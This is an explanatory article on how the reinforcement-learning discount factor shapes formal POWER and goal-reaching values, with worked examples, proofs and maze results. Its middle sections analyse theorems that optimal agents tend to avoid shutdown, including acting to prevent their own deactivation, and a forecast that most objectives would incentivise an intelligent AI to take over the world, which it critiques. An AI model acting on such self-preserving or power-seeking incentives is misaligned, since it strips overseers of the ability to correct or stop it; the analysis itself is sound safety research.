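# How the discount factor shapes formal power and goal-reaching values

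## Discounting, value and reachability: the concepts needed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, makes a sequence of choices and adjusts them to collect more reward. The discount factor (γ) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

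Changing the discount factor γ can change which behaviour is best. It also changes how much a position in the environment is worth, which affects two scores that researchers assign to positions. Formal power measures how well an agent could do from a position, averaged over many possible rewards, while a goal-reaching value measures how soon the agent can get from there to one particular target.

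### States, policies and visits

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. If every action has one certain outcome, the environment is deterministic. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

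A reward function completes the model by assigning a number to each state (in some versions, to each state and action). In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the environment without a reward function, which lets them study many reward functions in the same environment.

Here is a small deterministic example with five states:

```
Start ──> Cabin (stay forever)
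  │
  └────> Fork ──> Lake (stay forever)
           │
           └────> Hill (stay forever)
```

From Start the agent can step to Cabin or Fork, and from Fork to Lake or Hill. Cabin, Lake and Hill have no exits. Turner and colleagues use "1-cycle" for any state where the agent can remain by repeating one action, and "terminal state" for a state it cannot leave.

An agent at Start therefore has three possible futures, each with its own visit distribution. This distribution gives the number of visits to each state, with a visit at step t counted as γ^t. An agent that heads for Lake is at Start at step 0, at Fork at step 1, and at Lake from step 2 onward, so its counts are 1, γ and γ²/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 these are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. An agent that heads for Cabin instead has a count of 1 for Start and 9 for Cabin. Both sets of counts sum to 10. The total is 1/(1−γ) for every policy, so the choice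 of policy only changes how the visits are divided among the states.

The value of a state under a policy is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy achieves. For a fixed policy, γ affects only the discounted visits, and the reward function only supplies the numbers that multiply them.

Suppose the reward per step is 0.5 at Cabin, 1 at Lake and 0 in every other state. Going to Cabin is worth 0.5γ/(1−γ) and going to Lake is worth γ²/(1−γ), so Lake is the better choice exactly when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the values are 4.5 for Cabin and 8.1 for Lake. At γ = 0.4, they are about 0.33 and 0.27, so the best first move is toward Cabin, even though the environment and rewards are unchanged.

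### A weight on later reward, or a chance of stopping

The most direct way to read γ is as a weight on future rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) explains that it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends, and that it favours reaching a reward sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

The same arithmetic describes an agent that does not discount but might be stopped. Suppose that after every step the process ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the process has survived t chances of ending, which has probability γ^t. The expected undiscounted total is therefore the sum of γ^t times the reward at each step t, which is the discounted value. In the example at γ = 0.9, the agent reaches Lake with probability 0.81 and then collects ten rewards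 on average, which gives 8.1 as before.

Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) prove the general statement in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* and trace it to a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman. They point out that it holds only in expectation. Single runs can look very different. With literal stopping, 19% of the runs toward Lake end before the agent arrives and earn nothing.

The chance of stopping also has to be the same for every state and action. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that a constant γ may misdescribe termination that depends on the state or the action. If a robot is more likely to break on the stairs than in the hall, that risk belongs in the transition rule rather than in γ.

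If the discount factor γ is read as the probability that the process continues after each step, the process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This number is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight on a reward 100 steps away | Weight on a reward 1,000 steps away | Steps that hold 99% of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 44 |
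| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 4,603 |

For all three discount factors, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so the horizon is not a cut-off. The last column gives the number of steps needed to cover all but a small share ε of the weight, a stricter definition from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For a constant discount factor γ, this number is the base-γ logarithm of ε, rounded up.

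These differences matter in practice. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) describes γ = 0.99 as common for tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, but the paper's own tasks last up to 2,000 steps, and at that length this γ gives rewards in the second half almost no influence. The objective was the undiscounted total reward, yet discounting still improved performance because training without it was unstable. The γ in a trained system therefore often reflects what made training work rather than how much anyone values the future.

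### Goals and temporal distance

A goal-conditioned value is the discounted value of a state when the task is to reach a given goal state g. In the version most relevant here, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches g, and nothing before or after. Let T be the hitting time, the number of steps until that first arrival. The discounted reward from one run is γ^T, so a policy's value is the average of γ^T over runs (Jeon and Lee, 2026, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*).

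In a deterministic environment the optimal value has a very simple form. Any fixed route from s to g takes some definite number of steps n and earns γ^n. Since γ is below 1, every extra step lowers that number, so the best route is the shortest one. Write d(s, g) for the temporal distance, the least number of steps needed to get from s to g. (Mixing routes at random can't help, because an average of several γ^n is never larger than the largest of them.) The optimal value is therefore

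V*(s, g) = γ^d(s, g).

If no route exists, d is infinite and the value is 0, a convention that *PathBridger* (2026) states. In the example, the value of Start for the goal Lake is γ², and the value of Lake for the goal Start is 0, because temporal distance depends on direction.

If V*(s, g) is known exactly, its logarithm to base γ gives the number of steps on the shortest route from s to g. Because steps along a route add, values along it multiply. A route through an intermediate state w cannot be shorter than the shortest route, so V*(s, g) is at least V*(s, w) times V*(w, g). *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning method on this inequality.

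The optimal value also depends on how the reward is defined. If the agent can stay at a goal d steps away and receives 1 for every step it spends there, the optimal value is γ^d/(1−γ). *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) also treats a common alternative, a penalty of −1 per step until arrival, which gives −(1−γ^d)/(1−γ). For a goal ten steps away at γ = 0.99, the optimal value is about 0.90 with a single reward of 1 on arrival, 90.4 with a reward at every step on the goal, and −9.6 with the step penalty. All three values fall as d rises, so the conventions rank states identically, but values from different conventions are not comparable.

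### Average reward

As γ approaches 1, the total discount weight 1/(1−γ) grows without limit, and values usually grow with it. Multiplying a value by (1−γ) removes this growth and turns the discounted sum into a weighted average of rewards. The closer γ is to 1, the more evenly the weights spread over time.

In an MDP with finitely many states, as γ tends to 1, (1−γ) times a policy's value tends to the policy's long-run average reward per step. Dewanto and Gallagher review this relation and its consequences. In the example, the Lake policy's scaled value is γ², which tends to 1, and the Cabin policy's is 0.5γ, which tends to 0.5. The extra step on the way to Lake makes no difference in the limit, where only the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state (its recurrent state distribution) matters.

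If a goal gives reward only once, however, its scaled value, (1−γ)γ^d, goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, whatever the distance d. Average reward is therefore the same for a policy that reaches the goal and one that never does. The unscaled value, γ^d, goes to 1 for every reachable goal and stays at 0 for every unreachable one. Near γ = 1, it depends mostly on whether the agent can reach the goal and very little on how long that takes.

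### Two senses of "farsighted"

People call an agent farsighted when it gives substantial weight to late rewards, and also when it can work out the consequences of its actions many steps ahead. These properties are separate, because the discount factor sets the weight on late rewards, while planning depth depends on the algorithm and how much computation it has.

Some models vary the planning horizon and fix the discount factor. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) simulates players in an investor–trustee game who plan 0, 2 or 7 steps ahead. All of them have a discount factor of 1, so they don't discount later rewards within their planning window.

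*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) shows both limits in one agent, which searched ten steps ahead while the experimenters raised γ from 0.1 to 1.0. The agent always took a small immediate reward when γ was 0.4 or lower, finishing with 792 points, and followed the patient strategy when γ was 0.6 or higher, finishing with 33,000. At 0.5, where the two strategies were nearly tied, it switched between them erratically, which the paper attributes to the ten-step search limit.

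A planning horizon is easy to confuse with discounting, because a planner that looks exactly H steps ahead and ignores everything beyond acts like an agent that gives later rewards zero weight. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) treats this cut-off as a discounting scheme and notes that fixed-depth search in two-player games works this way.

A planner that searches only a few steps ahead can still account for the distant future. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds up the rewards over its planned steps, then adds a learned estimate of the rewards that come later. In one test environment, planning 5 steps ahead did much better than planning 1, while planning 9 eventually did no better than planning 5.

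Turner and colleagues' theory concerns optimal policies, so it places no limit on planning depth. In their results, changing γ changes only the weights on future rewards.

### From one task to many

For a single goal in a deterministic environment, γ^d ranks nearer states higher at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. When these values are summed over several goals, the ranking can depend on γ. For example, suppose one state is one step from a single goal and another is ten steps from each of two goals, with all other goals out of reach. The first state scores γ and the second scores 2γ^10, so the first scores higher when γ is below about 0.926 and the second scores higher when γ is above it.

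Turner and colleagues face the same trade-off over reward functions in general. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it with POWER, a rescaled average of optimal value over many reward functions. For each reward function, they subtract the present state's reward, which the agent receives whatever it does next, from the optimal value and multiply the rest by (1−γ)/γ. The weights on the remaining rewards then start at 1−γ and sum to 1, so POWER is on the scale of a single step's reward at every γ. POWER at γ = 1 means the limit as γ approaches 1.

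## Why long-run options decide power as the discount factor approaches one

At low γ, a state's value comes mostly from the next few rewards. As γ approaches 1, those rewards become negligible compared with later ones. In the limit, POWER depends only on what the agent can keep doing forever.

### What remains of a visit distribution

If an agent goes from Start through Fork to Lake and stays there, multiplying its discounted visits to each state by (1−γ) gives 1−γ for Start, γ(1−γ) for Fork and γ² for Lake. As γ approaches 1, these values tend to 0, 0 and 1, so only the stay at Lake counts in the limit.

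This happens in every environment with finitely many states. If an agent eventually leaves a state for good, its expected number of visits there is finite, so multiplying by (1−γ) shrinks it to zero as γ approaches one. If the agent keeps coming back, its discounted visits grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), which cancels the factor (1−γ). For example, an agent that alternates forever between two states makes 1/(1−γ²) discounted visits to the one it starts in and γ/(1−γ²) to the other. Multiplying by (1−γ) gives 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ), which both tend to one half. These limits form the recurrent state distribution (RSD), the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state.

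Turner and colleagues prove that POWER at γ = 1 is the best long-run reward per step among the RSDs the agent can reach, averaged over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward in the example is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From Start the agent can settle in the best of three places, so its POWER is 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. From Fork it can settle in the better of two, so its POWER is 2/3. At Cabin it has no choice, and its POWER is 1/2.

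POWER at γ = 1 depends on whether the agent can stay in a state, not only on whether it can visit. Suppose the agent could not stay at Lake or Hill and had to alternate between them. From Fork it could still visit both, but it would have a single RSD, half Lake and half Hill, and its POWER at γ = 1 would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. In an earlier version of their paper, Turner and colleagues use a similar contrast to argue against measuring power by reachability, since a reachability score ignores whether the agent can remain where the reward is high.

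Only non-dominated RSDs affect POWER at γ = 1. An RSD is non-dominated if some reward function makes it strictly better than every other reachable RSD. If the agent can stay at Lake, stay at Hill or alternate between them, alternating is dominated because it earns the average of the two rewards, which is never more than the higher one. Staying at a state is non-dominated whenever the agent can be sure of reaching it and remaining there, because a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere makes staying the unique best long-run plan.

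An option can be best for some reward functions at every γ below 1, but for almost none in the limit. Suppose the example also has a Bridge next to Start, and the wind carries the agent from Bridge to Lake or Hill with equal probability. If Bridge itself has a high reward and Lake and Hill are worth about the same, crossing it may be the best plan. But its RSD is half Lake and half Hill, while an agent that goes through Fork can pick the better one. The share of reward functions that favour Bridge therefore goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The earlier version of the paper includes a case of this kind.

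### What "most reward functions" means

Having more long-run options does not give more power under every way of assigning rewards. If Cabin is almost always worth 0.9 and Lake and Hill are almost always worth 0.1, Cabin is the better place to be. The earlier version of the paper avoided this problem by assuming that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution, but the final version replaces that assumption with a count.

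The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions made by permuting which states get which rewards. If a reward function gives 1 to one of the example's five states and 0 to the rest, its orbit has five members. In the long run, going to Fork is better under the two that put the reward at Lake or Hill, and going to Cabin is better under the one that puts it there. The other two put the reward at Start or Fork, where the agent cannot stay, so all long-run plans tie at 0. If all five rewards differ, the orbit has 120 members. The highest reward among Cabin, Lake and Hill is at Cabin in 40 of them and at Lake or Hill in the other 80.

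Turner and colleagues state their results for distributions over reward functions, which also have orbits. An inequality holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as violate it, ignoring ties. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, relabelling the states doesn't change the distribution, so it is the only member of its orbit and the inequality must hold for it.

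This sense of "most" is weaker than the ordinary one. It weights every relabelling equally, however strange the resulting goal, and is not an estimate of which goals people would give an agent.

### The permutation argument

Proposition 6.12 compares the POWER of two states at γ = 1. If the RSDs reachable from the first state include a relabelled copy of the non-dominated RSDs reachable from the second, the first state has at least as much POWER for most bounded reward distributions. If the first state can also reach a non-dominated RSD outside that copy, the reverse statement fails, and the first state's POWER is strictly greater whenever rewards are independent, identically distributed, bounded and continuous.

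The proof works by swapping labels, as Fork and Cabin show. If a distribution gives Cabin more POWER than Fork, then Cabin's expected reward is higher than the expected reward of the better of Lake and Hill, and so higher than Lake's alone. After the rewards of Cabin and Lake are swapped, Cabin has Lake's lower expected reward, and Fork offers the better of Hill's reward and Cabin's old one. That choice is worth at least as much as Cabin was before, so Fork now has more POWER than Cabin. Every distribution that favours Cabin therefore has its own partner, in the same orbit, that favours Fork, so the distributions that favour Cabin can never be the majority.

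Theorem 6.13 uses the same idea to predict where agents end up under average-optimal policies, which maximise long-run reward per step regardless of what happens on the way. If the larger of two sets of reachable RSDs contains a relabelled copy of the smaller, then for most distributions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an average-optimal RSD.

The theorem also requires that the two sets share no states with the agent's remaining non-dominated RSDs. Without this condition, the swap could also change the values of the agent's other options. Suppose the agent could also alternate between Cabin and a Harbour where it cannot stay. Exchanging the rewards of Cabin and Lake would then change the value of this third plan, which might become optimal even if it wasn't before.

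Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle, a state where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other 1-cycle, then for most distributions an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up somewhere else as to stay in the first one. The proof swaps the two 1-cycles. If a third 1-cycle is available, the reverse statement, that staying is at least as likely for most distributions, is false.

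For an ordinary 1-cycle, this is a weak conclusion. A robot that can stand still in the middle of a room will usually have somewhere better to stay forever, but it may still cross the middle many times. Shutdown is different if the model represents it as a terminal state. An agent can never leave a terminal state, so it can end up elsewhere only by never entering. Turner and colleagues use this fact to get from a result about final destinations to the conclusion that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

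### Ten elevenths, and how the states are drawn

The earlier version of the paper quantifies this in a small environment from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. One state represents deactivation, and the agent can stay in any state, which gives eleven self-loops. A longer cycle can't do better than staying in the best state it passes through, so only the self-loops need to be compared. With independent and identically distributed rewards, each self-loop is equally likely to be the best. The policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 (the Blackwell-optimal policy) therefore avoids deactivation for 10/11 of reward functions.

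Turner and colleagues add that the fraction stays the same if the agent has to prevent its own deactivation, no matter how complex the necessary actions are. Prevention takes a finite number of steps, so as γ approaches 1, the reward lost during those steps becomes negligible compared with the endless stream of better rewards that follows. At a fixed γ below 1, the agent may do better to accept deactivation if preventing it takes long enough.

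The number 10/11 also depends on how the modeller draws the states. Every state receives its own independent reward, so splitting one state into two gives it two chances to be the best. Suppose the modeller splits the off state into ten, perhaps to record what the agent left behind (a clean kitchen, a dirty kitchen, and so on). There are still ten other places to stay, so the fraction of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown drops to 1/2. With ninety off states it drops to 1/10, though the physical situation could be the same in all three models.

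In their earlier version, Turner and colleagues respond to a related worry, that nobody writes down a full model of a realistic task. They argue that they don't need to defend a specific model if every reasonable model would show the tendency. Whether every reasonable model would is a modelling judgement that can't be derived from the theorems. It is plausible when being switched off is one uniform condition and staying on allows many different futures, but much less so if outcomes after shutdown matter in as much detail as outcomes before it. For example, an agent that cares only about whether the kitchen ends up clean has no long-run reason to prefer being on in a clean kitchen to being off in one.

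The orbit version of the theory still has this dependence. It permutes rewards among the states of a given model, so the choice of states determines what counts as a relabelling.

### Whether the tendency grows with γ

In the example with uniform rewards, the share of reward functions that favor Fork does increase with γ. After scaling by (1−γ) and dropping the terms common to both routes, going to Cabin is worth Cabin's reward, and going to Fork is worth (1−γ) times Fork's own reward plus γ times the better of Lake and Hill. A uniform draw exceeds a number y between 0 and 1 with probability 1−y, so averaging over Fork's value, Cabin is the better first move with probability 1 − (1−γ)/2 − 2γ/3. Fork is therefore better for (3+γ)/6 of reward functions, which rises from 1/2 near γ = 0 to 2/3 near γ = 1. The earlier version of Turner and colleagues' paper gives the same formula.

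With k places to stay beyond Fork, the share is (1−γ)/2 + γk/(k+1):

| Places to stay beyond Fork | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.541 | 0.705 | 0.868 | 0.909 |
| 50 | 0.548 | 0.740 | 0.932 | 0.980 |

At γ = 0.1, increasing the number of places from 2 to 50 barely changes the share, because the agent's return depends mostly on the next reward, which is a single draw on either side. At γ = 0.9, the same increase raises the share from 0.650 to 0.932. The number of long-run options limits how strong the tendency can become, and γ determines how close it gets to that limit.

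*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation (Turner, 2022), gives a general result about the number of options but not about γ. Its lower bounds on the strength of these tendencies rise with the amount of power at stake. No theorem in it shows that the tendency grows steadily with γ, and its earlier version contains a counterexample to any simple rule of that kind. The counterexample compares one place to stay with another, as when Hill is removed from the example and the agent can either go straight to Cabin or pass through Fork to Lake. With uniform rewards, each choice is best half the time at every γ. With a reward distribution skewed toward high values, Cabin is better with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which rises from 0.5 to about 0.54 at γ = 0.5 and then falls back to 0.5.

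Skew in the rewards produces this hump because the route through Fork earns a weighted average of two draws. When most rewards are high and a few are very low, one bad draw often lowers the average, and a single draw is higher than the average more than half the time. The effect is largest when the two weights are equal and vanishes when either draw has all the weight.

In Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, Turner and colleagues compare states and actions at every γ, not only near 1, but these results require a stricter symmetry. The better-placed state or action must offer a copy of the other's complete visit distributions, including the states visited along the way, not just its RSDs. The original example does not meet this requirement because Cabin is one step from Start and Lake is two. Adding a Porch that the agent must cross to reach Cabin would fix this, since exchanging Porch with Fork and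 Cabin with Lake would map the route to Cabin onto the route to Lake. Fork would then have the advantage at every γ strictly between 0 and 1 whenever rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution. With uniform rewards at γ = 0.5, Fork would be the better choice with probability about 0.62, up from 0.58 without the Porch.

Without that symmetry, a low γ can reverse the tendency. The earlier version describes an environment where one action leads to a state with a further choice and a second action leads to a state with none. At γ = 0.12, with rewards skewed toward high values, the second action is more often optimal.

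#### From γ = 1 to γ below 1

An agent with discounted rewards always has γ below 1, so the limit results matter only if they carry over to nearby values. They do for POWER, because Turner and colleagues prove that it changes continuously with γ all the way up to 1. If one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 under a given distribution, it also has strictly more at every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment and the distribution.

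The final version of the paper leaves the corresponding step for the probability of being optimal to future work. A lemma in the earlier version shows that this probability is continuous in γ, including at 1, but it doesn't fill the gap. The lemma covers only continuous distributions with independent and identically distributed rewards, and it defines the probability at γ = 1 as the limit from below. Its result at γ = 1 therefore describes Blackwell-optimal policies, while Theorem 6.13 is about average-optimal ones.

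Average reward and discounting treat ties differently. Suppose Fork has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0. Every policy then has a long-run average of 0, so every policy is average-optimal, including one that goes straight to Cabin. But at any γ above 0, the agent should pass through Fork to collect its reward. When rewards are continuously distributed, exact ties between distinct RSDs have probability zero, so near γ = 1 the best policy almost always ends up where average reward is highest. This is why (3+γ)/6 tends to 2/3, the value given by counting long-run options. The same is not guaranteed for orbits of reward functions with many equal rewards.

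A low γ also does not rule out any behaviour. Turner and colleagues prove that if a set of policies is optimal for some reward function at one γ, then for any other γ strictly between 0 and 1 there is a reward function that gives the same optimal policies. In the earlier example, with rewards of 0.5 at Cabin and 1 at Lake, the agent heads for Lake at γ = 0.9 and for Cabin at γ = 0.4. With rewards of 4.5 at Start, 5 at Fork, 6 at Lake, 3 at Cabin and 0 at Hill, it heads for Lake at γ = 0.4 too. The agent now receives reward along the way for progress that it previously valued only for what came later. Changing γ changes which reward functions lead to a behaviour, so the theory's statements about tendencies depend on keeping the reward distribution fixed.

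### When the powerful choice is not the best choice

Optimal policies do not necessarily seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample, and adding a path from Cabin to Fork in the example reproduces its numbers. The agent can still stay at Cabin, so Cabin now gives access to three places to settle (Cabin, Lake and Hill), and with uniform rewards its POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4. Fork still gives access to two and has a POWER of 2/3, so going to Cabin seeks more POWER.

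Moving to Cabin gives the agent more power, but it is the best first move for only the 1/3 of reward functions that give Cabin a higher reward than Lake and Hill. If Lake or Hill has the highest reward of the three, the agent should go directly to Fork, because visiting Cabin uses a step that it could have spent at its destination.

This is consistent with Theorem 6.13, which correctly predicts that the agent is more likely to end up at Lake or Hill than at Cabin but doesn't identify a first move, since both moves lead there. The two tendencies agree when each action leads to its own separate set of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. When one action keeps all the options the other offers and adds more, POWER is higher after that action, even if most goals don't benefit from the addition.

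The earlier version of the paper also shows that if the agent can stay in its current state, no action seeks more POWER than staying there at γ = 1. Moving can preserve or reduce the agent's long-run options but cannot add to them, because the agent could already reach anything it can reach after moving. For example, if Start has a self-loop and there is no path from Cabin to Fork, POWER at γ = 1 with uniform rewards is 4/5 at Start, 2/3 at Fork and 1/2 at Cabin. Yet staying at Start forever is best for only a quarter of reward functions.

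At γ = 1, then, "seeking power" means not giving up options. This fits shutdown well, since entering a terminal state gives up all other options, but it fits resource acquisition less well. An agent that could earn a fortune tomorrow already has all the POWER at γ = 1 that the fortune would bring. Earning it raises the agent's POWER only when γ is below 1, because only then does the delay matter. The earlier version nevertheless concludes that Blackwell-optimal policies tend to accumulate resources. It presents this as a belief extrapolated from its results, and the limit theorems alone do not establish it.

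### What the theorems can support

People often cite these theorems to argue that advanced AI would seize power from humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments establish enough to support that conclusion. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful, including power. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would actually pursue it. The argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that these agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

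An agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it, because it has other goals too. Thorstad gives the example of money, which helps people get many things they want. Most people still wouldn't rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Wanting some money is also very different from wanting to control the world.

The formal model answers part of this objection. Its reward function represents everything the agent cares about, including any scruples, and an optimal agent takes whatever action is best overall. An action that serves one goal but harms the others too much is not optimal, so the gap Thorstad describes between what is useful and what an agent pursues cannot arise. But this moves the problem to the choice of reward functions. A person with scruples corresponds to one member of an orbit, and most of the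 other members assign the same numbers to states in ways that no one would choose or train for. The fact that most of them favour keeping options open is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose designers chose its goals carefully.

Turner and colleagues anticipated this in their earlier version. They acknowledge that a sufficiently tailored distribution could make any action look generally useful, and that their theorems do not show how hard it is to avoid power-seeking by rewarding good behaviour. They reply that plausible goals still favour power-seeking. An agent rewarded for every room it cleans, every cup of coffee it makes or every vaccine it creates earns nothing after it is deactivated. This reply is convincing for such open-ended goals, at least when γ is high. It is less convincing for goals that an agent can finish, or that give weight to obeying a request to stop.

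How far an agent would go remains an open question. Ten of the eleven self-loops in the deactivation example avoid shutdown, but nothing in the model indicates whether staying in any of them harms anyone. The earlier version explicitly leaves to future work the question of when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. Turner goes further in the dissertation and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This is a forecast about real environments, and Thorstad is right that the theorems do not imply it without additional premises about what the environment contains and how far the agent would go.

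POWER at γ = 1 can also count options that an agent is unlikely to find. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where every state has an astronomically large number of actions. Going left leads to a state where half the actions reach one terminal state and half reach another. Going right leads to a state where three terminal states are reachable, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. POWER at γ = 1 is higher on the right for most distributions because there are three options there and only two on the left. But an agent exploring at random would discover both options on the left and only one on the right, so it would have more power on the left.

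One remedy is a version of POWER that averages over the policies an agent knows how to produce, instead of the optimal ones. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent at the starting point that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. If it knows about everything except the two hidden terminal states, it has 3/4, and with full knowledge it has 5/6. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning, without moving.

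"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states the other main limits. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and the theory assumes that the agent sees the full state, while most real tasks are only partially observable. The paper also says that its results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner addresses the first limit by extending the results to a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them toward different outcomes.

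The earlier version also mentions that its results do not handle environments with only one RSD well. In such an environment, every state has the same POWER at γ = 1, so any difference between states must come from what happens before the agent reaches that RSD.

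## Power where every move can be undone

In the earlier example, the agent can never return to Fork after entering Cabin. In a maze or an open field, an agent can usually retrace its steps. When it can, every position gives access to the same long-run options, so every position has the same POWER at γ = 1. Below γ = 1, positions still differ in POWER, and the discount factor affects which have more and how much more.

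### Junctions at low γ, the middle at high γ

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, map POWER on a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells. The work is part of a series of experiments at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded. In the single-agent experiments, the agent can step to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is, and each cell's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For every sampled reward function, the experimenters computed the optimal values by value iteration, which updates each state's value from those of its neighbours until the values stop changing. The averages over reward functions therefore describe optimal behaviour, without the errors of a trained network.

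At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. It is roughly the same at every junction, wherever the junction is in the maze. Nearly all the weight falls on the next reward, so POWER is close to the expected maximum of the rewards the agent can collect in one step. From a dead end, the agent can reach two cells (the dead end itself and one neighbour), so the expected maximum is 2/3. It can reach three cells from a corridor cell, which gives 3/4, and four from a three-way junction, which gives 4/5.

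The experimenters compared two maze junctions that offer four options each. From one, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right of the maze, while from the other, more central one, it can reach any cell in seven steps or fewer. The two junctions have about the same POWER at γ = 0.01, but the more central one has more at γ = 0.99. As the experimenters raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, the POWER peaks moved from many scattered junctions to a few cells near the middle. A more irregular grid of 220 cells showed the same kind of change between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

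The experimenters describe this as POWER becoming more concentrated, which matches how the heat maps look. Each map scales its colours to its own highest and lowest values, so a difference of 0.01 can look as stark as a difference of 0.1. The maps therefore show how cells rank at a given γ, but not how much their POWER differs. In these mazes, POWER rises with γ in every cell, and all 31 cells approach the same limit, the expected maximum of 31 uniform draws, which is 31/32, or about 0.97.

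### How far apart two neighbours can be

Turner and colleagues prove an upper bound on these differences in their Proposition 5.5. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, the states differ in POWER by at most (c − b)(1 − γ).

In the proof, an agent in the worse state steps to the better one and continues from there. POWER excludes the present state's reward, so the first reward counted is the better state's, which is at least b and has weight 1−γ. Everything after that has weight γ and is worth the better state's POWER. The worse state's POWER is therefore at least (1−γ)b plus γ times the better state's POWER. Since no state's POWER can exceed c, the bound follows.

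With rewards between 0 and 1, neighbouring cells can differ in power by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.01 the bound is 0.99, which allows almost any difference.

By the same argument, if the agent needs k steps to get from the worse state to the better one, the gap is at most (c − b)(1 − γ^k). For two maze cells ten steps apart, this gives 0.096 at γ = 0.99 and 0.010 at γ = 0.999. So wherever the agent can always get back, all differences in POWER vanish as γ approaches one. This is compatible with the heat maps, because the pattern can become more global while the differences shrink toward zero.

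The time it takes to undo a move matters a great deal, though. If it takes 100 steps, the bound at γ = 0.99 is still 0.63, so the agent could lose nearly as much from that move as from a permanent one.

### Nine goals on a 3×3 grid

The pattern is exact for a simpler set of rewards. Suppose that one of n cells, chosen at random, has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the agent can stay in any cell. POWER is the optimal value minus the present state's reward, multiplied by (1−γ)/γ and averaged over goals.

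For a goal g that is d(s, g) steps away, the optimal value is γ^d(s, g)/(1−γ), so the rescaled value is γ^(d(s, g)−1). If the agent is already at the goal, it stays there and the rescaled value is 1. Averaging over all n goals gives

POWER(s, γ) = (1/n) × [1 + the sum of γ^(d(s, g)−1) over all goals g other than s].

On a 3×3 grid with moves in the four compass directions, the centre has four cells at distance 1 and four at distance 2, so its POWER is (5 + 4γ)/9. A corner has two cells at distance 1, three at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4, so its POWER is (3 + 3γ + 2γ² + γ³)/9. The POWER of the middle cell of an edge is (4 + 3γ + 2γ²)/9.

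| γ | Corner | Edge | Centre | Centre minus corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.337 | 0.448 | 0.560 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.569 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.208 |
| 0.99 | 0.9889 | 0.9922 | 0.9956 | 0.0066 |

The corner has about 60% of the centre's POWER at γ = 0.01 and more than 99% at γ = 0.99, but a heat map with rescaled colours would look much the same for all three rows, with a bright centre and dark corners. The gap between centre and corner is (2 + γ)(1 − γ²)/9, which rises slightly to about 0.235 near γ = 0.22, then falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

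### Near γ = 1, POWER measures average distance

When γ is close to one, γ^m is approximately 1 − m(1−γ). Putting this into the formula shows how far a cell's POWER falls short of its maximum of 1:

1 − POWER(s, γ) ≈ (1−γ) × (1/n) × [the sum of d(s, g) − 1 over all goals g other than s].

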